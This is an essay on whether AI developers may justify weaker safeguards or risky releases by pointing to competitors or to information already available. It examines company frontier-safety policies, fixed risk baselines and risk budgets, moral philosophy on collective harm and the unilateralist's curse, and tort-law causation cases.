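The same policy also uses a fixed baseline for one of its thresholds, which concerns help with new kinds of chemical and biological weapons. It compares a team using the model with a team that has access only to the best AI models of 2023, so the threshold won't move when a competitor releases a more dangerous model.

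Anthropic commits to delaying its most capable models, if necessary, when it has clear evidence that no competitor is close behind, or when it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can show that it has contained the catastrophic risk. Neither commitment covers a close race with a careless competitor, where a delay would set Anthropic back most and is perhaps most needed. The company says it might still pause in other cases. On 30 November, Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety measures could keep up.

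In August, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI was also changing its framework. OpenAI was still using the existing framework on 1 September, when it rated Astra "Critical" for hacking ability in *Path to Astra*. Astra was the first model to receive this rating, which is the highest and requires stronger safeguards.

### Why a company might want to match its rivals

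Safeguards can be expensive. Constantin reported that OpenAI's new monitoring added about 20% in computing overhead. If a company's safeguards turn away 100 would-be attackers a year and 90 of them use a rival's unguarded model instead, the company pays the full cost of its safeguards but stops only 10 attackers. It might reasonably prefer to spend the money on something more useful.

A different argument, from Anthropic, is that if one developer paused to improve its safety measures while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), Anthropic's chief executive adds that a leading company can get others to improve their safety practices. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices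 attracted them, and he says those companies then become much more interested in those practices.

The first argument holds if attackers switch to a rival model, which depends on conditions such as whether they know about it. The second is a reason to keep developing AI, but it supports weakening safeguards much less, since a company can often keep them without pausing development. If Amodei is right that competitors copy good practices, they may copy bad ones too.

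### Can a company check its rivals?

Before lowering its safeguards, a company would have to establish that the rival's model is equally dangerous, that the rival's safeguards are weaker, and that the change would not meaningfully increase the total risk. Williams and colleagues observed that none of the frameworks explained how a company would establish this.

Companies find it hard to tell whether even their own models have crossed a threshold. In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger protections before it had determined whether the model had crossed the threshold that required them. A different threshold was whether AI was doubling the pace of Anthropic's progress. In August 2026, Anthropic reported an acceleration of less than a factor of two. METR, which saw the unredacted report, calculated a factor of 1.97 from the private figures and thought it plausible that the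 company had crossed the threshold, though most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking it had not. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, notes that the public cannot see some of the forecasts behind Anthropic's later decision that it had met the threshold. A competitor would not be able to see them either.

Safeguards can be even harder to see from outside. A company may filter dangerous material out of its training data or watch for suspicious accounts without publishing the details. A rival that tests the model might miss these measures and conclude that the company has none. Competitive pressure makes this mistake more tempting, because the rival can then justify spending less on its own safeguards.

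Open-weight models are easier to check because anyone can download one and try to remove its safeguards, as Anthropic's researchers did with GLM-5.3. This is a practical reason for the EU's code to use open models as the comparison, but it does not show how many of a company's own users would switch to them.

### The least careful developer

Even with perfect information, letting each company match its rivals allows the least careful one to set the standard for all. Suppose five companies have safeguards scoring 90 on the imaginary scale, and each is willing to drop to just above the weakest. If a sixth company arrives with a score of 20, the other five soon drop to 21. Williams and colleagues call this a race to the bottom, and contrast it with a slower process in which many small reductions build up unnoticed.

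*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* points out that if companies, when assessing risk, take account of models they expect their competitors to build, each may act recklessly partly because it assumes the others will.

### Does the third developer matter?

The 2026 LessWrong post about careless laboratories rejects using marginal risk in this way. It argues that there are between three and ten leading AI developers, so each can be expected to add roughly a third to a tenth of the total risk. Dividing an unacceptable chance of human extinction by three or ten would not make it acceptable.

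A reader replied with the earlier example, in which each developer has an independent 80% chance of building a system that could kill everyone, and the first one built has a 90% chance of doing so. If a safe first system prevents later disasters, the chance of disaster with n developers is 0.9 × (1 − 0.2ⁿ).

| Developers | Chance that someone builds the system | Chance of disaster | Added by the last developer |
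|---|---|---|---|
| One | 80% | 72% | 72 points |
| Two | 96% | 86.4% | 14.4 points |
| Three | 99.2% | 89.28% | 2.88 points |

The reader's arithmetic was right, and the post's author conceded the point. A third of the total would be almost 30 percentage points, about ten times what the third developer adds. The author's shortcut works better when the risk is small. If each developer had a 1% chance of building the system, the third would add 0.88 points to a total of 2.67, which is nearly a third.

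But the example is a poor argument for letting the third developer go ahead. The developers are identical, so each can claim to be the third. Each can truthfully say that the chance of disaster would be 86.4% without it and that it adds only 2.88 points. Their three claims add up to 8.64 points, but the chance of disaster would fall by 89.28 points if all three stopped, so the claims leave out most of the risk.

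A rule that let any developer add up to 5 points of risk would stop the first and second developers, but it would allow a third if those two were already at work. The rule would therefore be most lenient when the existing risk was highest. The reader, who called the scenario terrible, agreed that such a calculation ignores the possibility that developers might coordinate.

The post's author also pointed out that a developer can reduce its marginal risk without slowing down by taking smaller steps. A single release that raised the risk by 63% would alarm people, but the same company could reach the same total with ten updates that each raised it by 5%. Another reader objected that nobody at the AI companies justifies their work this way, and that they believe they are improving the odds of a good future. That may be true of many employees, but the companies have written comparisons with competitors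 into their policies.

### A rule from the railways

Comparing a new system with existing ones can raise safety standards. European transport regulation has a principle called GAMAB, from the French for "globally at least as good", under which a new system must not be more dangerous than the current state of the art. If engineers build a safer signalling system, the next one has to match it, so the standard rises over time. But if an AI developer measures only the risk its model adds beyond the most dangerous models available, the standard falls whenever someone releases a more dangerous model.

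A railway also usually removes the old signals when it installs new ones, whereas an old open-weight model remains available. So GAMAB would not fully solve the problem for AI. Even if every new model were as safe as the safest existing one, the total risk of accidents would still grow with the number of models in use.

Williams and colleagues doubt that an airline could persuade a regulator to let it cut safety measures because a competitor had killed more passengers. They acknowledge that biologists sometimes reason similarly, treating one more laboratory working on a widely studied virus as a small added risk. But those laboratories work under strict regulation. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) notes that most mature safety-critical industries judge a system against criteria set in advance, with a stable baseline.

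### Keeping the baseline still

One remedy is to report every model's risk against a fixed baseline as well as against the last release. In the example of ten releases, the tenth developer would then have to report that risk had risen 5% from the previous model and 63% from the level before AI. Both figures are necessary because, against a 2023 baseline alone, a weak model published today might appear to add a lot of risk even though withdrawing it would change nothing. Alaga and Chen recommend that developers state which baseline they are using and prepare to reduce the combined risk by the time it becomes unacceptable.

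*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) shows how to estimate a fixed baseline. It breaks a misuse scenario into steps, uses historical frequencies and expert judgement to estimate each step for attackers without language models, and then estimates what changes when attackers have one. The method gets harder to check as fewer people work without AI. It also applies differently to the risk of losing control of an AI system, because that risk doesn't exist without AI and so has no pre-AI baseline.

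A fixed baseline only makes the increase visible, so somebody would also have to decide when to stop. *CENTRY* (2026) proposes a "risk budget" for AI systems, which limits how much expected harm each component may contribute. Governments could apply the same idea to the whole industry. With a cap of 1,250 attacks a year, they would allow the first four releases in the example and block the fifth.

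The fifth developer would complain that its model, like each of the four before it, added no more than 5%. Governments would need a fair way to share out the budget, and they would have to leave a margin because they could not recall open-weight models if the risk estimates were too low. The estimates would also be very uncertain because catastrophes are rare, which is one reason companies find marginal risk easier to measure than absolute risk.

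Limiting the pace of progress would avoid some of these difficulties. The LessWrong post suggested a maximum rate of increase in risk, which its author had not seen anyone else propose. In October, OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* called for AI companies and governments to pace development together. In November, Amodei called for laws that would include speed limits to stop AI from fully taking over its own improvement, along with wider measures to pace the most advanced models. A shared limit would remove the excuse that a competitor will go ahead anyway, as long as the competitor is bound by it too. But a speed limit doesn't set a maximum for total risk, so the total could still become unacceptable, only later.

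Public notice is a more modest remedy. OpenAI's clause required the company to announce any reduction in its safeguards, which would let outsiders challenge its reasoning. But attackers could learn from the announcement which model had become easier to misuse, and other companies could use it as a reason to weaken their own safeguards. If the company told a regulator first and published its reasons before the change took effect, people would have time to object.

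Developers can also commit to retesting their models. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* recommends retesting after any material change to a model's training data, design, tools or method of release. These triggers all concern the developer's own model, so they would not cover a case where another company's release made that model more dangerous. Anthropic's schedule is better in this respect because the company reports on all its public models every three to six months, whether or not they have changed. Retesting achieves less for an open-weight model because its developer can only warn people and hold back the next model.

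## Does it excuse a releaser that someone else would have done it?

Suppose a release added nothing because someone else would have published the same thing in the same week. The releaser could still have done something wrong. Concluding otherwise requires a moral premise, roughly that an act is wrong only if it makes things worse than they would otherwise have been. Philosophers have argued about this premise for half a century, mostly with examples unrelated to publishing.

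### George and the weapons laboratory

Bernard Williams (1973), in *Utilitarianism For and Against*, described George, a young chemist in poor health who cannot find work. His wife has to support the family, and the strain is harming their small children. An older chemist offers to get him a job in a laboratory that studies chemical and biological weapons, which George opposes. The older man replies that the laboratory will carry on whether or not George joins it, and that if he refuses, the job will go to another chemist who has no such scruples and would probably pursue the research more zealously.

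Most releasers say their release changes nothing. George has a better excuse, because his taking the job would probably slow the research down. A utilitarian, who judges acts by how much happiness they produce overall, would tell him to accept, but Williams thought that was the wrong answer.

Williams argued that each of us is "specially responsible" for what we do, not for what other people do. Utilitarians hold people equally responsible for the harm they do and the harm they fail to prevent, which Williams called negative responsibility. On that view, George could refuse if his rival were lazy, but because the rival is keen, George must spend his working life on something he detests. Williams called this an attack on George's integrity, meaning the link between his actions and his deepest convictions.

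Williams did not think this consideration is always decisive. In his other example, a captain is about to have twenty captives shot and offers to free nineteen of them if a visitor, Jim, shoots one. Williams thought the utilitarian was probably right that Jim should shoot. But he added that if Jim refused and the captain said "you leave me with no alternative", the captain would be lying. By the same reasoning, someone who withholds a dangerous result does not make a rival publish it.

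This argument is stronger as a defense of people who refuse than as a criticism of people who go ahead. It explains why George may turn the job down, but it doesn't count against a scientist who sincerely believes in publishing everything, because that scientist betrays no conviction by publishing.

### How often does an act make no difference?

Jonathan Glover (1975), in *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It*, discussed a similar scientist. He observed that the scientist's excuse covers far too much, since it would also excuse a hired killer or a police torturer, jobs that somebody will always take. But he thought the excuse was hard to answer for anyone who, like him, judges acts by their consequences.

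Some people who use the excuse mean only that their contribution is tiny. Glover imagined 100 armed bandits who raid a village and each steal one villager's lunch. A week later they feel guilty, so each bandit instead takes one bean from each of the 100 plates. Nobody can notice the loss of one bean, and every bandit thinks he has done no harm, but the villagers have again lost their whole lunch. Glover concluded that if 100 such acts together do noticeable harm, each person is responsible for a hundredth of it. The same reasoning applies to a series of releases that each raise the risk by too little to detect.

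An election is different because it has a sharp threshold, so an extra vote for a candidate who has already won doesn't change the result. Glover accepted that consequences give no reason against an act that truly makes no difference. He did not think it helped to ask "what if everyone did that?", because a full description of the scientist's act would include the fact that someone equally qualified would otherwise take the job. If everyone in exactly that position took the job, the result would be the same.

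Glover doubted that many acts make no difference merely because someone else would have done them. A scientist who takes a weapons job gives up the chance to do something more useful, and makes such work slightly more respectable among his colleagues. Refusing on principle can influence other scientists, whereas a rival who merely failed to get the job would not influence them. If the scientist accepts but plans to work slowly, he has to deceive his employers every day, and the habit may spread to the rest of his life. Glover also described spirals, in which the number of people who do something affects how many do it next. A race to the bottom in safety measures is one example.

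Side effects like these could matter for a release too. A famous laboratory that publishes an already available method may make publishing such methods seem normal. But Glover admitted that side effects will not always count against the act. An obscure scientist with a large family and no other prospects might have good enough reasons to take the job.

### Acts that are wrong together

In *Reasons and Persons* (Parfit, 1984), Derek Parfit proposed that an act can be wrong because it is one of a set of acts that together harm people, even if it harms nobody by itself. In his example, two gunmen shoot a man at the same time, and either bullet alone would have killed him. If we consider only the effects of each gunman's own act, we have to conclude that neither did wrong, which Parfit called absurd.

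This proposal needs a limit on who belongs to the set. The man would also have lived if both gunmen and the dancer Fred Astaire had acted differently, but Astaire had nothing to do with his death. Parfit therefore counted only the smallest group whose members could have prevented the harm by all acting differently.

Suppose two researchers, Anna and Ben, independently discover how to make a poison. Anna publishes on Monday and Ben on Friday. A murderer follows Ben's instructions but would otherwise have found Anna's. Ben can truthfully say that he made no difference, and so can Anna, because Ben would have published on Friday whatever she did. The victim would have lived only if both had kept quiet, so the group includes them both, and on Parfit's account both acted wrongly.

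Suppose instead that Ben had meant to keep the method secret, and published only because Anna's paper was already out and hospitals needed his details to treat victims. If Anna had kept quiet, Ben would have too, and nobody would have died. The smallest group that could have prevented the deaths by keeping quiet is now Anna alone. Parfit reached the same verdict in a similar case, where he blamed only the first of two people. The first gives a man a poison that will soon kill him painfully. The second saves someone else's life in a way that unavoidably kills the poisoned man sooner and painlessly.

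If this is right, the excuse depends on what the releaser would have done if the information had not been public. The existence of another copy may excuse someone who published only because the information was already out, but not someone who would have published anyway. Outsiders will often find it hard to tell which is true, though if the releaser had long kept the information secret, that is some evidence that they published only because it was already out.

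Parfit's account has a difficulty with latecomers. He imagined altruists who pour water into a cart for thirsty men, and said that someone who finds the cart already full has no moral reason to add more. He stated this rule for benefits. If it applied to harms too, a late publisher would have no moral reason to hold back once others had done all the damage. But the rule would also excuse both gunmen, as long as each knew that the other was about to shoot.

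Parfit also rejected giving everyone an equal share of the total. Suppose four people can save 100 trapped miners, and a fifth person could save ten others elsewhere. If all five go to the mine, each has a share of 20 lives, so the fifth person seems to do more good there. But the ten others die needlessly. The LessWrong author who divided the risk from AI among the leading developers made the same kind of calculation.

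### A small chance of making all the difference

Shelly Kagan thought consequentialists could usually solve the problem without appealing to groups. *Do I Make a Difference?* (Kagan 2011) uses the example of a butcher who orders chickens in crates of 25. Most purchases have no effect, but every 25th one triggers an order for another crate. A customer who doesn't know which purchase will be the trigger has a 1 in 25 chance of causing 25 more chickens to suffer. The expected harm is one more chicken suffering, the same as if the butcher ordered a new chicken after every sale.

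A releaser who says that a release will almost certainly make no difference still has to account for the small chance that it will. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a releaser is 99% sure that attackers already have an equivalent, and that 500 people will die if the releaser is wrong. The expected number of deaths is five. Releasers seldom know what every attacker has, so they will often face this kind of uncertainty.

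But Kagan's answer fails if the releaser knows that someone else would have released the information. He imagined a light at the butcher's counter that shows green whenever the next purchase will not trigger an order. A customer who sees the green light can buy a chicken knowing that this won't harm any other chickens. By the same reasoning, a gunman who is certain that the other gunman will shoot adds no expected harm by shooting too.

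In a 2011 reply to Kagan, Julia Nefsky objected that not every case of collective harm has a trigger. One of Kagan's examples is a torture machine with 1,000 switches, each of which raises the current too little for the victim to feel, so perhaps no single switch makes the pain worse. Kagan acknowledged that such cases needed a more complicated answer.

Budolfson (2018), in *The inefficacy objection to consequentialism*, criticised the expected-value answer even for cases with triggers, because the chance of being the trigger may be much lower than it seems. If the butcher routinely orders too many chickens and throws some away, a purchase might have only a 1 in 1,000 chance of adding a crate of 25. The expected harm would then be a fortieth of a chicken, which the pleasure of eating the chicken might outweigh.

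Nefsky has her own account of why people should act in these cases. *Featured Philosop-her* (Nefsky, 2016) discusses a voter who thinks that voting for Hillary Clinton makes real progress towards electing her, even though one vote will not decide the result. Nefsky thinks the voter has something right. On her account, an act can help to bring about an outcome without making a difference to it, provided that the outcome is still open when the person acts, meaning that it could fail to happen partly because too few people act that way.

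Nefsky's account, if applied to harm, would distinguish early releases from late ones. While only a few copies of a stolen hacking tool are online, the tool may still become scarce, so someone who posts another copy helps the attackers even if no single copy is decisive. Once the tool is on thousands of computers and nobody could make it scarce again, another copy no longer helps them, and the account gives no reason against posting it.

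In *What Is the Point of Helping?*, Fanciullo argues that Nefsky's account gives problematic results in some cases, and that even if people have a reason to act when they seem to make no difference, it cannot be the one Nefsky identifies.

### The unilateralist's curse

People who say that someone else will release the information are often right, and *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) explains one reason why. Suppose several people could each release something on their own, all of them want what is best for everyone, and the release would do more harm than good. Each person judges this independently and may get it wrong. The release happens if even one of them wrongly thinks it would do more good than harm, so it becomes more likely as the number of people grows. Bostrom and his co-authors call this the unilateralist's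 curse.

The chance that someone releases the information grows with the number of people who could, just as the chance of an accident grows with the number of laboratories. If each of ten people has a 10% chance of wrongly judging the release safe, the chance that at least one of them releases is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%, even if nobody is selfish, reckless or biased towards publishing. This figure assumes that their errors are independent. If all ten relied on the same flawed safety study, they would tend to be wrong together, and the chance would be closer to 10%.

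Each of the ten can also work out that there is a 61% chance that at least one of the other nine will release. "Someone else will probably do it" is therefore true for all of them. But it is true only because everyone acts on their own judgement, and the result changes a great deal if they follow a different rule:

| Rule that all ten people follow | Chance of the harmful release |
|---|---|
| Release if someone else probably will | 100% |
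| Release if you think it is safe | 65% |
| Release only if at least one other person also thinks it is safe | 26% |
| Let one person decide for everyone | 10% |
| Release only if at least six of the ten think it is safe | 0.015% |

If all ten treated the prediction that someone else would release it as an excuse, even those who thought the release harmful would go ahead, and the prediction would be certain to come true. It would almost always be false if they all agreed to follow the majority instead. The prediction cannot justify the practice of acting alone, because that practice makes it true.

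Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity", under which people in this situation become less willing to act alone. They describe three ways to do this:

- **Sharing evidence and reasoning.** This may settle the disagreement, but people do not always know who else could act. Sharing the evidence may also amount to releasing the dangerous information.
- **Correcting for one's own optimism.** Before acting, each person asks how good the release is likely to be if everyone else has judged it harmful. This requires no communication, but people usually have to estimate how many others could act, and the calculation is often too hard to do in practice.
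- **Deferring to the group.** People can keep their own opinions but follow a law, an institution or a majority vote. In 1974 American microbiologists paused research on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different sources, until a conference the following year agreed on guidelines.

Deference works less well across borders. If each country follows its own laws, the most permissive one can decide for everyone. A group that wants to message other stars, for example, needs only one country that allows it. It is also unclear who should vote. Limiting the vote to people able to make the release excludes those who never developed the ability because they thought it too dangerous, as well as the millions of people the release might affect.

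A more basic objection is that people who acted alone have often done good. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, which revealed how badly the Vietnam War was going for the United States. Most of his colleagues with access would presumably have voted against the leak. Bostrom and his co-authors concede that history does not clearly support their principle, and the forum post *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* emphasises this. They reply that people may remember the successes better than the failures, and that a wider vote might have supported Ellsberg. They also suggest that scholars in the past were too obedient, so the curse may have offset that bias. Scientists today win prizes for being first, which makes the bias towards obedience weaker.

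### What a court would ask

When a defendant says the damage would have happened anyway, judges usually begin by considering whether it would have happened without the defendant's negligence (the "but-for" test). Fordham (2003), in *Causation in the Tort of Negligence*, calls this test adequate when there is only one possible cause and one defendant, but too simple for more complicated cases.

For example, two careless campers each start a fire, and the fires merge and burn down a house that either would have destroyed alone. Under the but-for test, neither camper would be liable, because the other's fire would have burned the house anyway. The owner would get nothing, even though he could have recovered damages if only one camper had been careless. American courts therefore generally treat each fire as a cause, which is close to Parfit's conclusion about the gunmen.

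*Fairchild v Glenhaven Funeral Services Ltd and others* (2002) dealt with a different problem, in which nobody could tell who had caused the harm. The workers had developed mesothelioma, a fatal cancer, after more than one employer had negligently exposed them to asbestos dust. According to the headnote, a single fibre was as likely as many fibres to have triggered the disease. The workers therefore could not show which employer's dust was responsible, and on the but-for test they would have lost against every employer.

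The House of Lords, then the UK's highest court, unanimously ruled for the workers. Law Gazette's *Personal injury law* quotes Lord Bingham as saying that a ruling for the employers would "reflect no credit on the law". In *Barker v Corus (UK) Ltd* (2006), the Lords later limited each employer's payment to its share of the risk. Parliament soon reversed this for mesothelioma and made each responsible employer liable for the full amount.

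In 2011 the UK Supreme Court described this as a special rule for an unusual disease, but applied it to an employer whose asbestos had raised a worker's risk only 18% above the risk from the general air. The employer had to pay even though the worker would probably have become ill anyway. So adding a risk that is small compared with the baseline is not always a defence.

The asbestos cases don't settle whether a court would treat someone who publishes information or an AI model the same way. A victim who could not tell which of several equally capable models an attacker had used would face a problem much like the asbestos workers'. But in *Barker*, Lord Hoffmann limited the rule to cases where the other possible cause worked in the same way. Two similar AI models might meet this condition, but a model and a library book might not.

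This situation also differs from asbestos cases because an attacker chooses to cause the harm. A court would have to consider whether that choice relieved the publisher of responsibility, and whether the publisher owed the attacker's victims a duty of care at all. The victim would also have to prove that publishing was careless. A publisher who could no longer argue that the release made no difference might still argue that publishing something already available was reasonable.
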